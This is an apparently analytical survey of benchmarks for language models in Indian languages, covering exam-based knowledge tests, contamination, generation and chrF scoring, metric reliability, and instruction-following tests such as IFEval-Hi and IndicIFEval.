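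The problem may be worse for models that reason before they answer. In Devane and colleagues' results, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B averaged 39.0%, nine points below the base version of Gemma-2-9B. But Sarvam AI reports that it scored 73.7% on MILU, above a tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma at 69.2%. The two tests cover different subjects, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large change in rank.

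NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's 2026 comparison takes each model's answer from the text it writes, and tuned models no longer look weak. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 77.9% on the original MILU after continued training on Indian-language text. The finished, tuned model scored 90.1% on MILU-1.5. Cleaning the test explains only a small part of this gain.

### A translated English test

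Three tests from 2025 made different choices from MILU's, and they complement it to different degrees.

*IndicMMLU-Pro* (KJ, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is a machine translation of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, into nine languages. Most questions have ten options, so random guessing gets little more than 10%. GPT-4o scored from 38.5% in Tamil to 44.8% in Hindi. Ten of the other models, including IndicBERT and MuRIL, scored between 9.9% and 13.2% in every language they were tested in. These scores are all close to chance, so XLM-R's slight lead over the rest of the ten means little.

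Every item in the benchmark is a multiple-choice question, and the only measure is the percentage of correct choices. A model could get full marks without writing a sentence of Hindi, so the benchmark doesn't test generation in any useful sense, although the abstract says that it covers "language comprehension, reasoning, and generation".

Translation gives every language the same questions, so a comparison between Hindi and Tamil is fairer than on MILU. But when KJ and colleagues translated the questions back into English, the Tamil ones matched the originals less closely than the Hindi ones, which may account for some of GPT-4o's lower score in Tamil.

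### Professional fields

Devane and colleagues, of the BharatGen programme, also used Indian exams but chose questions in four professional fields, namely agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. Their benchmark, BhashaBench V1, has 74,166 questions, 52,494 in English and 21,672 in Hindi, from more than 40 kinds of government and professional exam. Most of the exam papers were PDF files, so the team extracted the questions with text recognition and a language model, and experts then checked them.

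Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had the highest average at 67.3%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 66.2%. GPT-4o scored 76.5% in law, 73.5% in agriculture, 59.7% in Ayurveda and 55.0% in finance. The finance part tests calculation as much as knowledge, since more than 10,000 of its questions are in categories called "problem solving" and "mathematics for finance". GPT-4o's low score there is probably due to difficulty with calculation rather than ignorance of Indian banking. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, scored 71.1% in finance, although it was behind GPT-4o in the other three fields.

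Nearly all the models did better in English than in Hindi. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 78.8% on the English law questions and 71.0% on the Hindi ones. But the questions differ between the two languages, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of working in Hindi.

### Smaller languages, and grammar apart from knowledge

*INDICPARAM* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) covers languages that exam-derived tests had mostly left out. It has 13,207 questions in 11 languages, including Bodo, Dogri, Konkani, Maithili, Rajasthani and Santali, and a separate set that mixes Sanskrit with English. The questions are specialised because they come from the 2012–2018 language and literature papers of UGC-NET, a national examination for people who want to teach at a university or begin a doctorate.

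Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 58%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 45%. After correction for guessing, these scores become 44% and 27%. In Bodo, GPT-5 scored 31.6%, not far above chance. The amount of web text in a language doesn't explain all the differences. FineWeb2 contains 17 million words of Sanskrit and 1.5 billion of Marathi, yet Gemini scored 72.4% in Sanskrit and 55.7% in Marathi. The large amount of English writing about Sanskrit literature may have helped.

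Annotators also marked whether each question tested knowledge or language (grammar and linguistics). This could show whether a model lacks facts or a grasp of the language. Gemini scored 58% on the knowledge questions and 69.8% on the language ones, and most other models also did better on language.

This result calls for some caution because only 0.6% of the Gujarati questions, about six, are about language, and none of the Bodo questions are. The grammar questions also test knowledge about a language, such as the name of a construction, so a model could answer them without being able to write a grammatical paragraph.

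Some details in the paper are inconsistent. It gives GPT-5 54.8% on knowledge and 52.5% on language but only 45% overall, though an overall score should lie between its two parts. Maheshwari and colleagues also describe their scoring as log-likelihood in one place and as short written answers in another. The exact ranking is uncertain because the choice of scoring method affected chat models' results on MILU. The low scores in most of these languages are probably real, because they recur across 20 models from many developers.

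### Exam papers in the training data

Past exam papers are on the web, often with their answers, so a model may have seen test questions in training. Researchers call this contamination, and it can raise a model's score without helping it answer questions it hasn't seen.

Studies of other tests suggest that contamination is common. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) checked seven models against seven widely used multilingual tests and found signs of contamination in almost every combination. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) compiles results from several such studies, including one in which Llama-3.1-8B showed signs of contamination on six of seven tests. None of the seven is drawn from Indian exams, so this is only indirect evidence about MILU.

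Translating a test doesn't remove the problem of contamination. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports that training two models on translated versions of MMLU and two other English tests raised the models' scores on the English originals. The reverse may also happen, which would give a model trained on MMLU-Pro in English an unfair advantage on IndicMMLU-Pro.

Many small models scored close to chance on MILU in 2024, even though the exam papers it draws on were already online, so having the questions on the web doesn't guarantee a high score. Larger models memorize more of their training data, and MILU itself has been public since 2024, so contamination may explain some of the rise to 90%, but the published scores don't show how much.

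To limit contamination, *INCLUDE* (2024), a multilingual test that also uses regional exams, took much of its material from PDFs and textbooks, which are less likely to be in web training data. It also estimated contamination separately for each language and kept some questions private for later checks. Another remedy is to use new exam papers, which Indian authorities set regularly. UGC-NET takes place twice a year, and a test made from its latest papers would contain questions that can't have been in existing models' training data.

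### Recognising an answer and using it

Recognising a right answer is easier than producing it, and the correction for guessing doesn't account for this. Qwen3-30B scored 78.7% on MILU-1.5 but only 34.2 out of 100 in Indian languages on *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), which asks factual questions without answer options. The missing options explain only part of the gap, because the questions also differ and a language model grades the IndicQuest answers.

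The exam-derived tests described here also don't measure whether a model can use the facts it recalls or explain them well. One MILU question asks how much money the PM-Kisan scheme pays to small farmers. A model that picks the right amount may still be unable to tell a farmer whether she qualifies or what to do when a payment doesn't arrive, or it may answer her in poor Telugu.

The main argument for exam questions is practical. Maheshwari and colleagues paid annotators one dollar for every ten questions, or about $1,300 for all of IndicParam. Grading needs no further human labour, and two laboratories that use the same procedure should get the same result. The official answers aren't perfect, but grading against them leaves far less room for personal judgement than grading an essay.

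The large number of questions also makes the average scores precise. With 4,099 Punjabi questions, the sampling error in GPT-4o's MILU score is about 1.3 points either way. For a single subject with 100 questions, it is nearly nine points, so claims that a model is weak on, for example, Punjabi-language law questions need more care.

Low scores are more informative than high ones about whether a model is fit to advise people, provided that the scoring method suits the model. A model that can't pick the PM-Kisan payment from four amounts shouldn't advise farmers about the scheme, but picking the right amount is only the easiest part of advising them.

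## Writing text: summaries, translation and generated answers

Generation means composing text in the language being tested, such as a summary in Tamil, rather than choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question. A farmer whose payment hasn't arrived needs an answer in a few clear sentences, and the only way to test whether a model can write them is to have it write.

A three-word answer taken from a passage is harder to classify as generation. The model outputs Tamil words, but it can copy them from the passage, endings included, so a correct answer shows almost nothing about whether it could write a sentence of its own. Such answers belong with reading comprehension, even in benchmarks described as generation tests. If the passage is in English and the answer must be in Tamil, the model has to produce the words itself. But many of these answers are names, such as "Rajiv Gandhi", which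 the model may only need to transliterate.

### The IndicNLG Benchmark

Kumar, Shrotriya and colleagues (2022), in *IndicNLG Benchmark*, assembled about 8.4 million examples in the same 11 languages as IndicGLUE. There are five tasks:

- write the first sentence of a person's Wikipedia article from the table of facts beside it (nine languages only)
- write a headline for a news article
- shorten an article's first sentence to a headline
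- reword a sentence without changing its meaning
- write a question that fits a given sentence and answer

For ten of the languages, the headline task reuses IndicGLUE's articles but drops the four options, so models have to write the headline. The best average word-overlap score (ROUGE-L) was 48.6 out of 100. This left much more room for improvement than the 95.9% for choosing a headline, although the two scores aren't directly comparable.

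Kumar and colleagues built the datasets automatically. For instance, they treated two Hindi sentences as paraphrases if both had the same English version in a collection of translations. Native speakers then checked samples in four languages. More than 90% of the headlines fitted their articles, but 22% of the Kannada pairs labelled as paraphrases were unrelated sentences. In Kannada, 64% of the biography sentences contained facts missing from the table, which a model could only have guessed or remembered.

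The benchmark was meant for small models that researchers fine-tune, or train further on one task. About 80% of each dataset was for training. The score therefore reflects how well a model writes headlines after seeing thousands of similar ones, rather than how well it writes one on request. It can also reflect oddities of the data. A version of AI4Bharat's IndicBART trained only on Assamese headlines scored 71.6, while one trained only on Hindi headlines scored 34.6 despite having five times as many examples. IndicBART is unlikely to have written better Assamese than Hindi, so perhaps the Assamese headlines were more formulaic.

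### IndicGenBench

IndicGenBench, from 2024, has five parts and covers 29 languages in 13 scripts. It suits models that work from a prompt. In the main experiments, Singh and colleagues gave each model one solved example and then the test item.

| Part | What the model receives | What it writes | Languages | Test items per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossSum-IN | An English news article | A summary in the Indic language | 29 | 500 |
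| Flores-IN | A sentence in English or the Indic language | A translation into the other | 29 | 1,012 |
| XQuAD-IN | A passage and question in the Indic language | A short answer in that language | 12 | 1,190 |
| XorQA-IN-XX | An English passage and an Indic-language question | A short answer in the Indic language | 28 | 539 |
| XorQA-IN-EN | The same passage and question | A short answer in English | 28 | 539 |

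Three of IndicGenBench's five parts are question answering over a passage, and one of those requires no output in an Indic language. Only CrossSum-IN and translation out of English require a model to write whole sentences in an Indic language. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not test long-form writing.

The material comes from four existing datasets. Professional translators, paid between $2.80 an hour (Pashto) and $15.90 an hour (Tibetan), translated the English items into the languages each dataset lacked. For CrossSum-IN, they translated only the summary and left the article in English. The XorQA questions were originally in Bengali and Telugu, so they translated them first into English and then into the other languages.

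Singh and colleagues extended existing datasets instead of writing new ones partly because there is little text in the smaller languages. Translation also gives every language the same items, which makes it easier to separate skill at the task from command of the language. The English items had already passed their makers' quality checks, so the team could concentrate on the translations.

The drawback is that the content isn't very Indian. The paper's sample sentence for Konkani, a language of Goa and the coast around it, is about a woman who won acclaim for urban education in Atlanta. Reusing datasets can also carry over their mistakes. The sample Hindi item for CrossSum-IN pairs an article about a delayed Mars lander with a summary about the space shuttle Discovery. A model that summarised this article correctly would get a poor score. One example doesn't show how common such mismatches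 are, but it is a reason to be cautious in interpreting low summarisation scores.

### Scoring by shared characters

Singh and colleagues score the short answers by token-F1 and the summaries and translations by chrF, which compares sequences of characters. They avoided word-based measures because these are unreliable for low-resource languages. BLEU, the traditional measure for translation, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) explains that in a highly inflected language, one slightly wrong ending keeps every sequence that includes the word from matching the reference.

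Popović (2015), in *CHRF*, proposed taking all character sequences of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, and calculating two quantities for each length. Precision is the share of sequences in the model's text that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of sequences in the reference that also occur in the model's text. With *P* and *R* as the averages over the six lengths, the score is:

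chrF = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* ÷ (β² × *P* + *R*)

In chrF, β sets how much more recall counts than precision. It is usually 2, according to Language Weaver's translation-software guide *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*. Scores normally range from 0 to 100.

Suppose the reference is the Tamil word *vīṭukaḷukku*, "for the houses", and a model writes *vīṭukaḷ*, "houses", without the case ending. Every letter sequence in the model's word also occurs in the reference, so *P* is 1. The model's word covers 7 of the reference's 11 letters, 6 of its 10 letter pairs, and so on down to 2 of its 6 six-letter sequences. *R*, the average of these shares, is 0.51. The score is 5 × 0.51 ÷ (4 + 0.51), about 0.56, or 56 out of 100. A measure that compares whole words would give zero. The partial credit seems fair, since the model got the noun and the plural right.

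Popović compared the measures with people's rankings of translations from English into Hindi, and none agreed closely. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, a word-based measure scored 0.20, while the character-based chrF scored 0.25 with β = 1 and 0.29 with β = 3.

A text in the wrong script scores close to zero, however good it is. When Google's PaLM-2-L was given a solved example in the target language, its summaries in the higher-resource languages averaged 25.2. With an English example they averaged 0.4, probably because the model replied in English. With a Hindi example the average was 4.7 in the higher-resource languages but 13.8 in the low-resource ones. This may be because the model wrote in Hindi, which shares the Devanagari script, and therefore characters, with many of the low-resource languages. A very low score may therefore mean that a model wrote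 in the wrong language, rather than that it can't write the one requested.

### Understanding a language and producing it

A model has to understand Santali to translate it into English, but it has to write Santali to translate in the other direction. Comparing the two directions therefore roughly separates understanding from production. The table shows chrF scores on Flores-IN for PaLM-2-L, the best model overall in Singh and colleagues' tests, and for GPT-4.

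| Languages by amount of web text | PaLM-2-L, out of English | PaLM-2-L, into English | GPT-4, out of English | GPT-4, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 56.9 | 68.2 | 36.2 | 59.6 |
| Medium | 45.9 | 65.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Low | 41.9 | 62.6 | 29.9 | 50.5 |

PaLM-2-L scored 15 points lower in the low-resource group than in the higher-resource group when it had to write the Indic language, and less than 6 points lower when it only had to understand it. On XorQA, its score also fell more for answers in the language of the question (from 41.9 to 34.6) than for English answers to the same questions (from 57.3 to 53.9). Singh and colleagues conclude that models are better at understanding the lower-resource languages than at writing fluently in them.

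This is a reasonable reading of PaLM-2-L's scores, but it fits GPT-4's less well. GPT-4's score fell by about 6 points when translating out of English and 9 when translating into it. GPT-4 was already weak at writing the higher-resource languages, so its score out of English had less room to fall.

Scores for translation into English are also easier to compare across languages, because they all use the same English references. Scores for translation out of English use different references for each language, and where spelling is less standardized, a good translation can easily differ from the reference. Some of PaLM-2-L's 15-point drop may come from this.

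chrF can hide bad writing in languages that resemble Hindi. Native speakers reviewed PaLM-2-L's summaries and translations in five languages, with 20 examples for each task. In Awadhi, Haryanvi and Chhattisgarhi, the model mixed in Hindi words and used the wrong forms of main verbs. These languages share a script and much vocabulary with Hindi, so a partly Hindi sentence still matches many characters in the reference. The score of 41.9 may therefore overstate how well the model writes them.

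### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models do better on IndicGenBench's questions. In *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 27-billion-parameter base version of Google's open Gemma 3 model scored 77.8 on XQuAD-IN, compared with 69.3 for PaLM-2-L. On XorQA it scored 70.4 when answering in English and 46.0 when answering in the Indic language, up from 55.9 and 37.4, but the gap between English and Indic answers remains. The gains are approximate because the prompts may have contained different numbers of solved examples.

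The report also averages its IndicGenBench results into one figure, which covers the three question-answering parts and translation but not summarisation. Short answers about passages therefore make up three-quarters of this "generation" score.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* compares 2026 models on translation from English, using Flores-IN. It scores the translations with chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts matching single words and word pairs. The low-resource group consists of Assamese, Bodo, Konkani, Maithili, Sanskrit and Santali.

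| System | Twelve larger languages | Six low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans2 (1B parameters) | 53.8 | 38.7 |
| Sarvam-translate (4B) | 52.9 | 38.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 44.2 | 18.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, base (120B) | 32.0 | 12.9 |

Open general-purpose models still score much lower in smaller languages than in larger ones. Unsettled spelling can't be the main reason, because the first two systems, which only translate, score much higher against the same references. In Bodo, IndicTrans2 scored 44.0 and Gemma-4-31B scored 19.5, although Gemma is about 30 times larger. Gemma was probably trained on too little Bodo.

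Even so, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat chose Gemma over the specialist systems to translate their training documents into the larger languages. In their development tests, scores on single sentences didn't reliably predict how well a system would translate a complete document with equations, tables or code. Flores-IN consists of single sentences, so its scores are of limited use for choosing a system to translate such documents.

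The comparison on Flores-IN doesn't break down translation into English by language, but the same study also tested both directions on IN22-Gen. *Samasāmayik* (2026) describes IN22-Gen as a set of 1,024 sentences in all 22 scheduled languages, mainly from Wikipedia and other websites. For translation into English, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Super scored 63.4 and Sarvam-105B scored 59.2. For translation out of English, Sarvam led with 47.1 to Nemotron's 43.0. The ranking also reversed with direction on a set of conversational sentences.

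This reversal is better evidence than the PaLM-2-L result that a model's ability to understand a language can differ from its ability to write it. Within each direction, both models were scored against the same references, so differences between languages in spelling or word length can't explain the reversal. Nemotron may also write better English, which would explain some of its lead when translating into English, but not Sarvam's lead in the other direction.

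*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tests translation out of English and includes closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had BLEU scores of 37.6 in Hindi, 15.0 in Bengali and 14.3 in Marathi, while the older GPT-4o had 36.7, 16.6 and 14.0. Either OpenAI's models have hardly improved at this kind of translation, or BLEU can't detect the improvement.

### Good texts with low scores

Overlap measures score a text by its resemblance to the reference, but a good text can look quite different. Hindi has at least two common words for a house, *ghar* and *makān*. They share no characters in Devanagari, so a model that uses one where the reference uses the other gets no credit for the word. Comparing characters instead of whole words therefore doesn't solve the problem of synonyms, although it does solve that of word endings.

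Comparison with a reference text is less reliable for summaries than for translations, because two writers can choose different facts as well as different words. Fine-tuning results on CrossSum-IN suggest that scores also depend heavily on style. With one solved example in the prompt, PaLM-2-XS, one of the smaller versions of the model, averaged 18.4 in the higher-resource languages. After training on about 100 examples per language, it averaged 28.5, above the 25.2 of the much larger PaLM-2-L with one example. A hundred summaries are too few to teach a model much Telugu, so it more likely learned how long BBC summaries are and how they usually begin.

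*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 evaluation metrics with human ratings in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu. Three models wrote summaries of BBC articles and translations of sentences from the FLORES collection, and two native speakers per language rated each text from 1 to 5. Discarding texts on which the raters disagreed strongly left about 2,600 summaries and 2,600 translations.

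A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure rose and fell exactly with the ratings. ChrF's correlation averaged 0.22 over six aspects of quality, including accuracy and fluency. The best version of ROUGE reached 0.23, but the team had picked it from 48 versions using the same ratings. COMET, a model trained to predict people's ratings of translations, reached 0.25. DeepSeek-V3, a language model prompted to give marks, did best among the measures tested on both tasks, with 0.29. None of these correlations is high enough to trust the score of a single text. Disagreement between the raters partly explains the low correlations, since their overall ratings of the Marathi translations correlated at only 0.44.

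Averages over many texts are more dependable than scores for single texts. ChrF ranked the three translation systems in the same order as the raters did, but it reversed the raters' order for one of the three pairs of summarisers. Three systems are too few to show how reliable such rankings are in general.

Trained measures such as COMET are one proposed replacement for overlap scores, and they are less affected by rewording. COMET's scores barely moved when Kulkarni and colleagues replaced words with synonyms and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase human-written summaries. Negating a verb lowered the scores sharply in Tamil and Telugu, but they stayed fairly stable in the other four languages tested. A measure that gives "the payment arrived" and "the payment did not arrive" almost the same score is a poor check on accuracy.

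BERTScore may separate systems too little to be useful. *Cross Lingual Abstractive Summarization for Marathi* (2026) trained a small version of IndicTrans2 on five mixtures of data to summarise Marathi text in English. ROUGE-L ranged from 37.2 to 72.6, while BERTScore ranged only from 98.6 to 99.1. The ROUGE-L range probably exaggerates the differences in quality, because the three highest-scoring versions had trained on data from the same source as the test and could have learned its typical wording. But the five versions probably differ more in quality than their BERTScores suggest.

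Language models that grade other models' texts are now the main alternative, and using them can change the ranking. In translation out of English on IN22-Gen, Gemma-4-31B scored 49.7 on chrF++ and Sarvam-105B scored 47.1. On the Indic Translation Bench, where NVIDIA and AI4Bharat used a model as the judge, Sarvam scored 81.5 and Gemma 58.7. The two tests use different material, so the change of measure may not fully explain the reversal. Having native speakers rate the same translations would show which ranking is more accurate.

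## Following instructions that a program can check

Verifiable instructions are ones a program can check, such as a limit of three paragraphs or a ban on commas. The model still has to write free text, but the program scores only whether the text meets these constraints. This avoids the problems of comparing free text with a reference, and the tester doesn't need a human reader or a second model to judge the output.

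### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of test for English. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts built from 25 types of verifiable instruction. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to 487 words.

To make the prompts, the team added one to three random constraints to a simple request such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove combinations that made no sense, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words. They also used it to reword the remaining prompts, so that a model couldn't do well by handling only one phrasing. They then edited the prompts by hand.

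A program checks whether the reply follows each constraint, but even simple checks can go wrong. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type can keep the text from matching. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two scores. Strict scoring checks the reply as written. Loose scoring also checks seven altered versions, made by removing asterisks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these, and accepts the reply if any version passes. This keeps an added opening such as "Sure, here it is" from causing a failure, but it can also accept a reply that breaks its word limit.

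The results can be averaged over prompts or over single constraints:

- prompt-level accuracy = prompts with every constraint met ÷ all prompts
- instruction-level accuracy = constraints met ÷ all constraints

Suppose a test has three prompts, and a model meets the only constraint in the first, one of two in the second, and all three in the third. Its prompt-level accuracy is 67%, because it fully satisfied two of the three prompts. Its instruction-level accuracy is 83%, because it met five of the six constraints. On IFEval, GPT-4's strict scores in 2023 were 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level, while Google's smaller PaLM 2 S got 43.1% and 55.8%.

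Prompt-level accuracy falls quickly as constraints are added. A model that meets each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all the constraints in 51% of three-constraint prompts. Prompt-level scores from two tests are therefore hard to compare unless their prompts have similar numbers of constraints.

### Constraints that don't carry over

Many of IFEval's constraints rely on features of written English.

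| Constraint | Example | Problem in Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Letter case | Answer entirely in capitals | Indian scripts have no capital letters |
| First word | Begin the second paragraph with a given word | The word may not fit there grammatically |
| Sentence count | Write at least 25 sentences | Hindi and several other languages don't end sentences with a full stop |
| Word count | Write 450 to 500 words | One Tamil word can do the work of several English ones |
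| Letter count | Use a given letter at least six times | A checker built for English may accept only the letters A to Z |
| Keyword | Use a given word at least three times | Endings change the form of the word |
| Format | Put the whole reply in JSON, a data format | None in principle |

Grammar can make a first-word constraint that works in English unworkable in Hindi. An English text can begin with "in", but Hindi puts the equivalent word after the noun, so "in the house" is *ghar mẽ*, literally "house in". No normal Hindi sentence can start with *mẽ* in this sense.

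Errors in counting sentences come mostly from the checker. Hindi sentences end with a vertical stroke called a danda, so a program that counts full stops could treat a whole essay as one sentence. Word-count requirements are harder to fix, because a 600-word minimum requires more content in Tamil than in English.

Other languages also allow constraints that English doesn't. *M-IFEval*, by Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, added instructions specific to French, Japanese and Spanish, such as a ban on katakana, one of the Japanese scripts. For Indian languages, Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that future tests could require romanised text or the Indian number system, which counts in lakhs (hundred thousands) and crores (ten millions).

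### IFEval-Hi

To avoid the problems of translation, Kamath and colleagues at NVIDIA had new prompts written in Hindi. Five annotators spent ten weeks on the 848 prompts of IFEval-Hi. The benchmark keeps 22 types of constraint and omits those that make no sense in Hindi, such as changes of letter case. The subjects come from Wikipedia categories about India, including its history, philosophy and festivals. One prompt requires an opinion on reforming the education system, written entirely in Hindi and using the letter *śa* at least six times.

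The checker also needed changes for Hindi. NVIDIA's *IFEval-Hi Evaluation Framework* describes a version that treats the vertical stroke as the end of a sentence and accepts letters from outside the English alphabet. It also ignores some spelling differences, such as the dot that distinguishes the letter *qa* from *ka*, which many writers leave out. The maximum length of a reply rises from 1,280 tokens to 4,096 because Hindi text often takes more tokens. Under the old limit, a reply could have failed a word minimum or lacked a required ending only because the program had cut it off.

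Scores ranged from 36.1% for NVIDIA's small Nemotron-Mini-4B to 76.8% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning setting. NVIDIA's other 4-billion-parameter model, built for Hindi, scored 51.7%. Kamath and colleagues copied IFEval's metrics and constraints to make the two tests directly comparable. But the prompts are different, so a lower score in Hindi doesn't necessarily mean that a model follows Hindi instructions less well than English ones.

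### How IndicIFEval handles keywords

IndicIFEval, which AI4Bharat published in February 2026, covers 14 languages: Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Odia, Punjabi, Sanskrit, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. It has around 800 prompts per language in two subsets, one translated from IFEval and one built from Indian texts.

For the translated subset, Jayakumar and colleagues first edited the English prompts and dropped those too hard to translate, which left 490 of the 541. They replaced some American and European references with Indian ones. For example, a request for places to visit in Bohemia became one about Chennai, and the forbidden words changed from Czech names to local ones such as "Marina" and "Mylapore". Other changes are superficial, such as replacing a US president's advice on what to do with a dime with an Indian prime minister's advice on a rupee.

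Keywords need special care because each one occurs both in the prompt and in the data that the checker uses. If a program translated the two separately, a Hindi prompt might ask for *ghar* while the checker searched for its synonym *makān*. Jayakumar and colleagues prevented this as follows:

1. They extracted the keyword from the English prompt and translated it alone.
2. They put the translated keyword into the English prompt in place of the original.
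3. They translated the resulting mixed-language prompt with Sarvam-Translate.
4. A program checked that the keyword was still there. If it wasn't, they inserted it by hand.

Some keywords still caused trouble. "Mom" and "mother" both became *mā̃* in Hindi, so a prompt that required both words required the same word twice. In such cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested an alternative.

One native speaker per language then checked the prompts and could reject any that were wrong. In the translated subset, the number accepted ranged from 440 of 490 in Assamese to all 490 in Malayalam. The annotators also corrected keywords in the 200 prompts that had them, and the number of corrections ranged from five in Malayalam and Urdu to 61 in Sanskrit. 321 prompts were accepted in every language, and comparisons between languages use only these.

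### Prompts built from Indian texts

Even a good translation can contain an unnatural constraint, such as a keyword that few Tamil writers would use in that context. The grounded subset therefore starts from existing text. Jayakumar and colleagues picked about 30 characteristic words per language from a large collection of Indian documents. They then searched for passages that already met a constraint, such as containing one of these words exactly twice, and gave each passage to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote a request that could plausibly have produced it.

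One Malayalam prompt asks for a newspaper feature that begins with "Kozhikode:" and covers conflict between people and wildlife near that city. The constraint is natural because newspaper reports often begin with a place name. The method also ensures that at least one real text meets the constraint, which translation can't guarantee.

The grounded subset uses only six types of constraint: including a given word, avoiding it, using it a set number of times, starting with it, writing a set number of sentences, and writing a set number of paragraphs. Jayakumar and colleagues chose these because they had caused the most trouble in translation.

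The annotators rejected more of these prompts, but the rate varied widely by language: they accepted 257 of 439 in Assamese and 409 of 414 in Punjabi. Each language had only one annotator, so the difference may reflect how strict each person was as much as how well Gemini writes Assamese and Punjabi.

### Results on the translated prompts

The table shows prompt-level accuracy with loose scoring for some of the models tested. The Indian-language scores are averages over the 14 languages. The English scores are for the English versions of the translated prompts.

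| Model | English | Translated subset | Grounded subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3 | 87.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9 | 79.8 | 75.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.2 | 72.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.8 | 71.1 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 81.9 | 60.1 | 60.2 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 77.3 | 38.8 | 49.8 |
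| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 38.2 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.2 | 18.3 | 52.7 |

On the translated prompts, Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points lower in Indian languages than in English, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 43 points lower. A model can therefore follow instructions well in English and still fail most of the same instructions in Indian languages. Across all the models, the average score was 82.1% in English, 65.4% in Hindi, 49.2% in Odia and 47.1% in Sanskrit. With 321 prompts, sampling error is about three points either way even for a model that scores 90% in a language, so Gemini 3 Pro's one-point lead over GPT-5 is weak evidence that it is the better model.

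Models followed format constraints best, probably because bullet points and JSON look much the same in every language. The largest gap for Hindi was on prompts that required a reply in English, where accuracy was 28 points lower than with the English prompts. The gaps for other kinds of constraint were 11 to 16 points. Across the Indian languages, the Llama and Aya models lost more than 50 points on prompts that required a reply in English.

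All these prompts involve letter case, so a model has to switch to English and then get the capitals right. Jayakumar and colleagues found that some replies stayed in the language of the prompt, while others were in English but ignored the rule about capitals. Comparing these results with those for English prompts is somewhat unfair, since a model that receives the English version doesn't have to switch languages. But people do make such requests, for example when they want a letter in English and find it easier to explain in Hindi.

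Google's Gemma models were much better at this, with a gap of only eight points. When asked to reply in another named language, they did better with Indian-language prompts than with English ones. With English prompts, they often added a translation or a romanised version in brackets, which breaks a rule that allows only one language, though many readers would find it helpful.

Reasoning before replying also helped. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have an optional "thinking" mode, in which they write out intermediate steps first. Turning it on added about five to eight points and narrowed the gap with English at nearly every size. The gap hardly narrowed for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, perhaps because it is too weak to use the extra steps. The comparison included only Qwen3 models, so the benefit may differ for other families.

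### When a keyword changes its form

Models were good at avoiding forbidden words and much worse at including required ones. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that models understand a word well enough to avoid it but have difficulty producing its exact form.

At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. Any reply leaves out most of the words in a language, so a model that ignores a ban on a word will often comply with it by accident. It is less likely to use a required word by accident, especially the right number of times.

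Word endings probably widen the difference. The Tamil word for "house" is *vīṭu*, but "in the house" is *vīṭṭil* and "to the house" is *vīṭṭukku*. Suppose a prompt requires *vīṭu* three times, and the model writes a natural paragraph about a family that eats in the house, sleeps in the house and returns to the house. A checker that looks for the exact word would count zero uses. Searching inside longer words would find *vīṭu* in *vīṭukaḷ*, "houses", but not in *vīṭṭil*, because the end of the noun itself has changed.

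When an instruction bans a word, exact matching makes the opposite error. A reply could use the Tamil for "in the house" ten times and still pass a check that bans *vīṭu* ("house"). Compared with a Tamil reader's judgment, exact matching can therefore underrate models at including words and overrate them at avoiding words.

It isn't entirely clear what a fair rule would be. Someone who asks for the word *vīṭu* may want that exact form, as in a spelling exercise, but more likely wants a text about a house, so accepting a list of inflected forms would suit most requests better. The grounded subset partly avoids the problem by taking keywords in forms that occur in real text. For example, an Odia prompt about the history of a revenue board requires *rahilā*, "remained", exactly twice. But another writer could cover the same history without using that verb form.

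### Why the two subsets rank models differently

Gemini 3 Pro did best on the translated subset with 90.0% but scored only 62.6% on the grounded one, behind Qwen3-14B at 70.0% and Llama-3.1-8B at 64.1%. Llama-3.2-1B was the weakest model on the translated subset, with 18.3%, but scored 52.7% on the grounded one. On the grounded prompts in Hindi, it scored 60.8%, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 58.9%. A model with one billion parameters is very unlikely to follow Hindi instructions as well as Gemini 3 Pro does.

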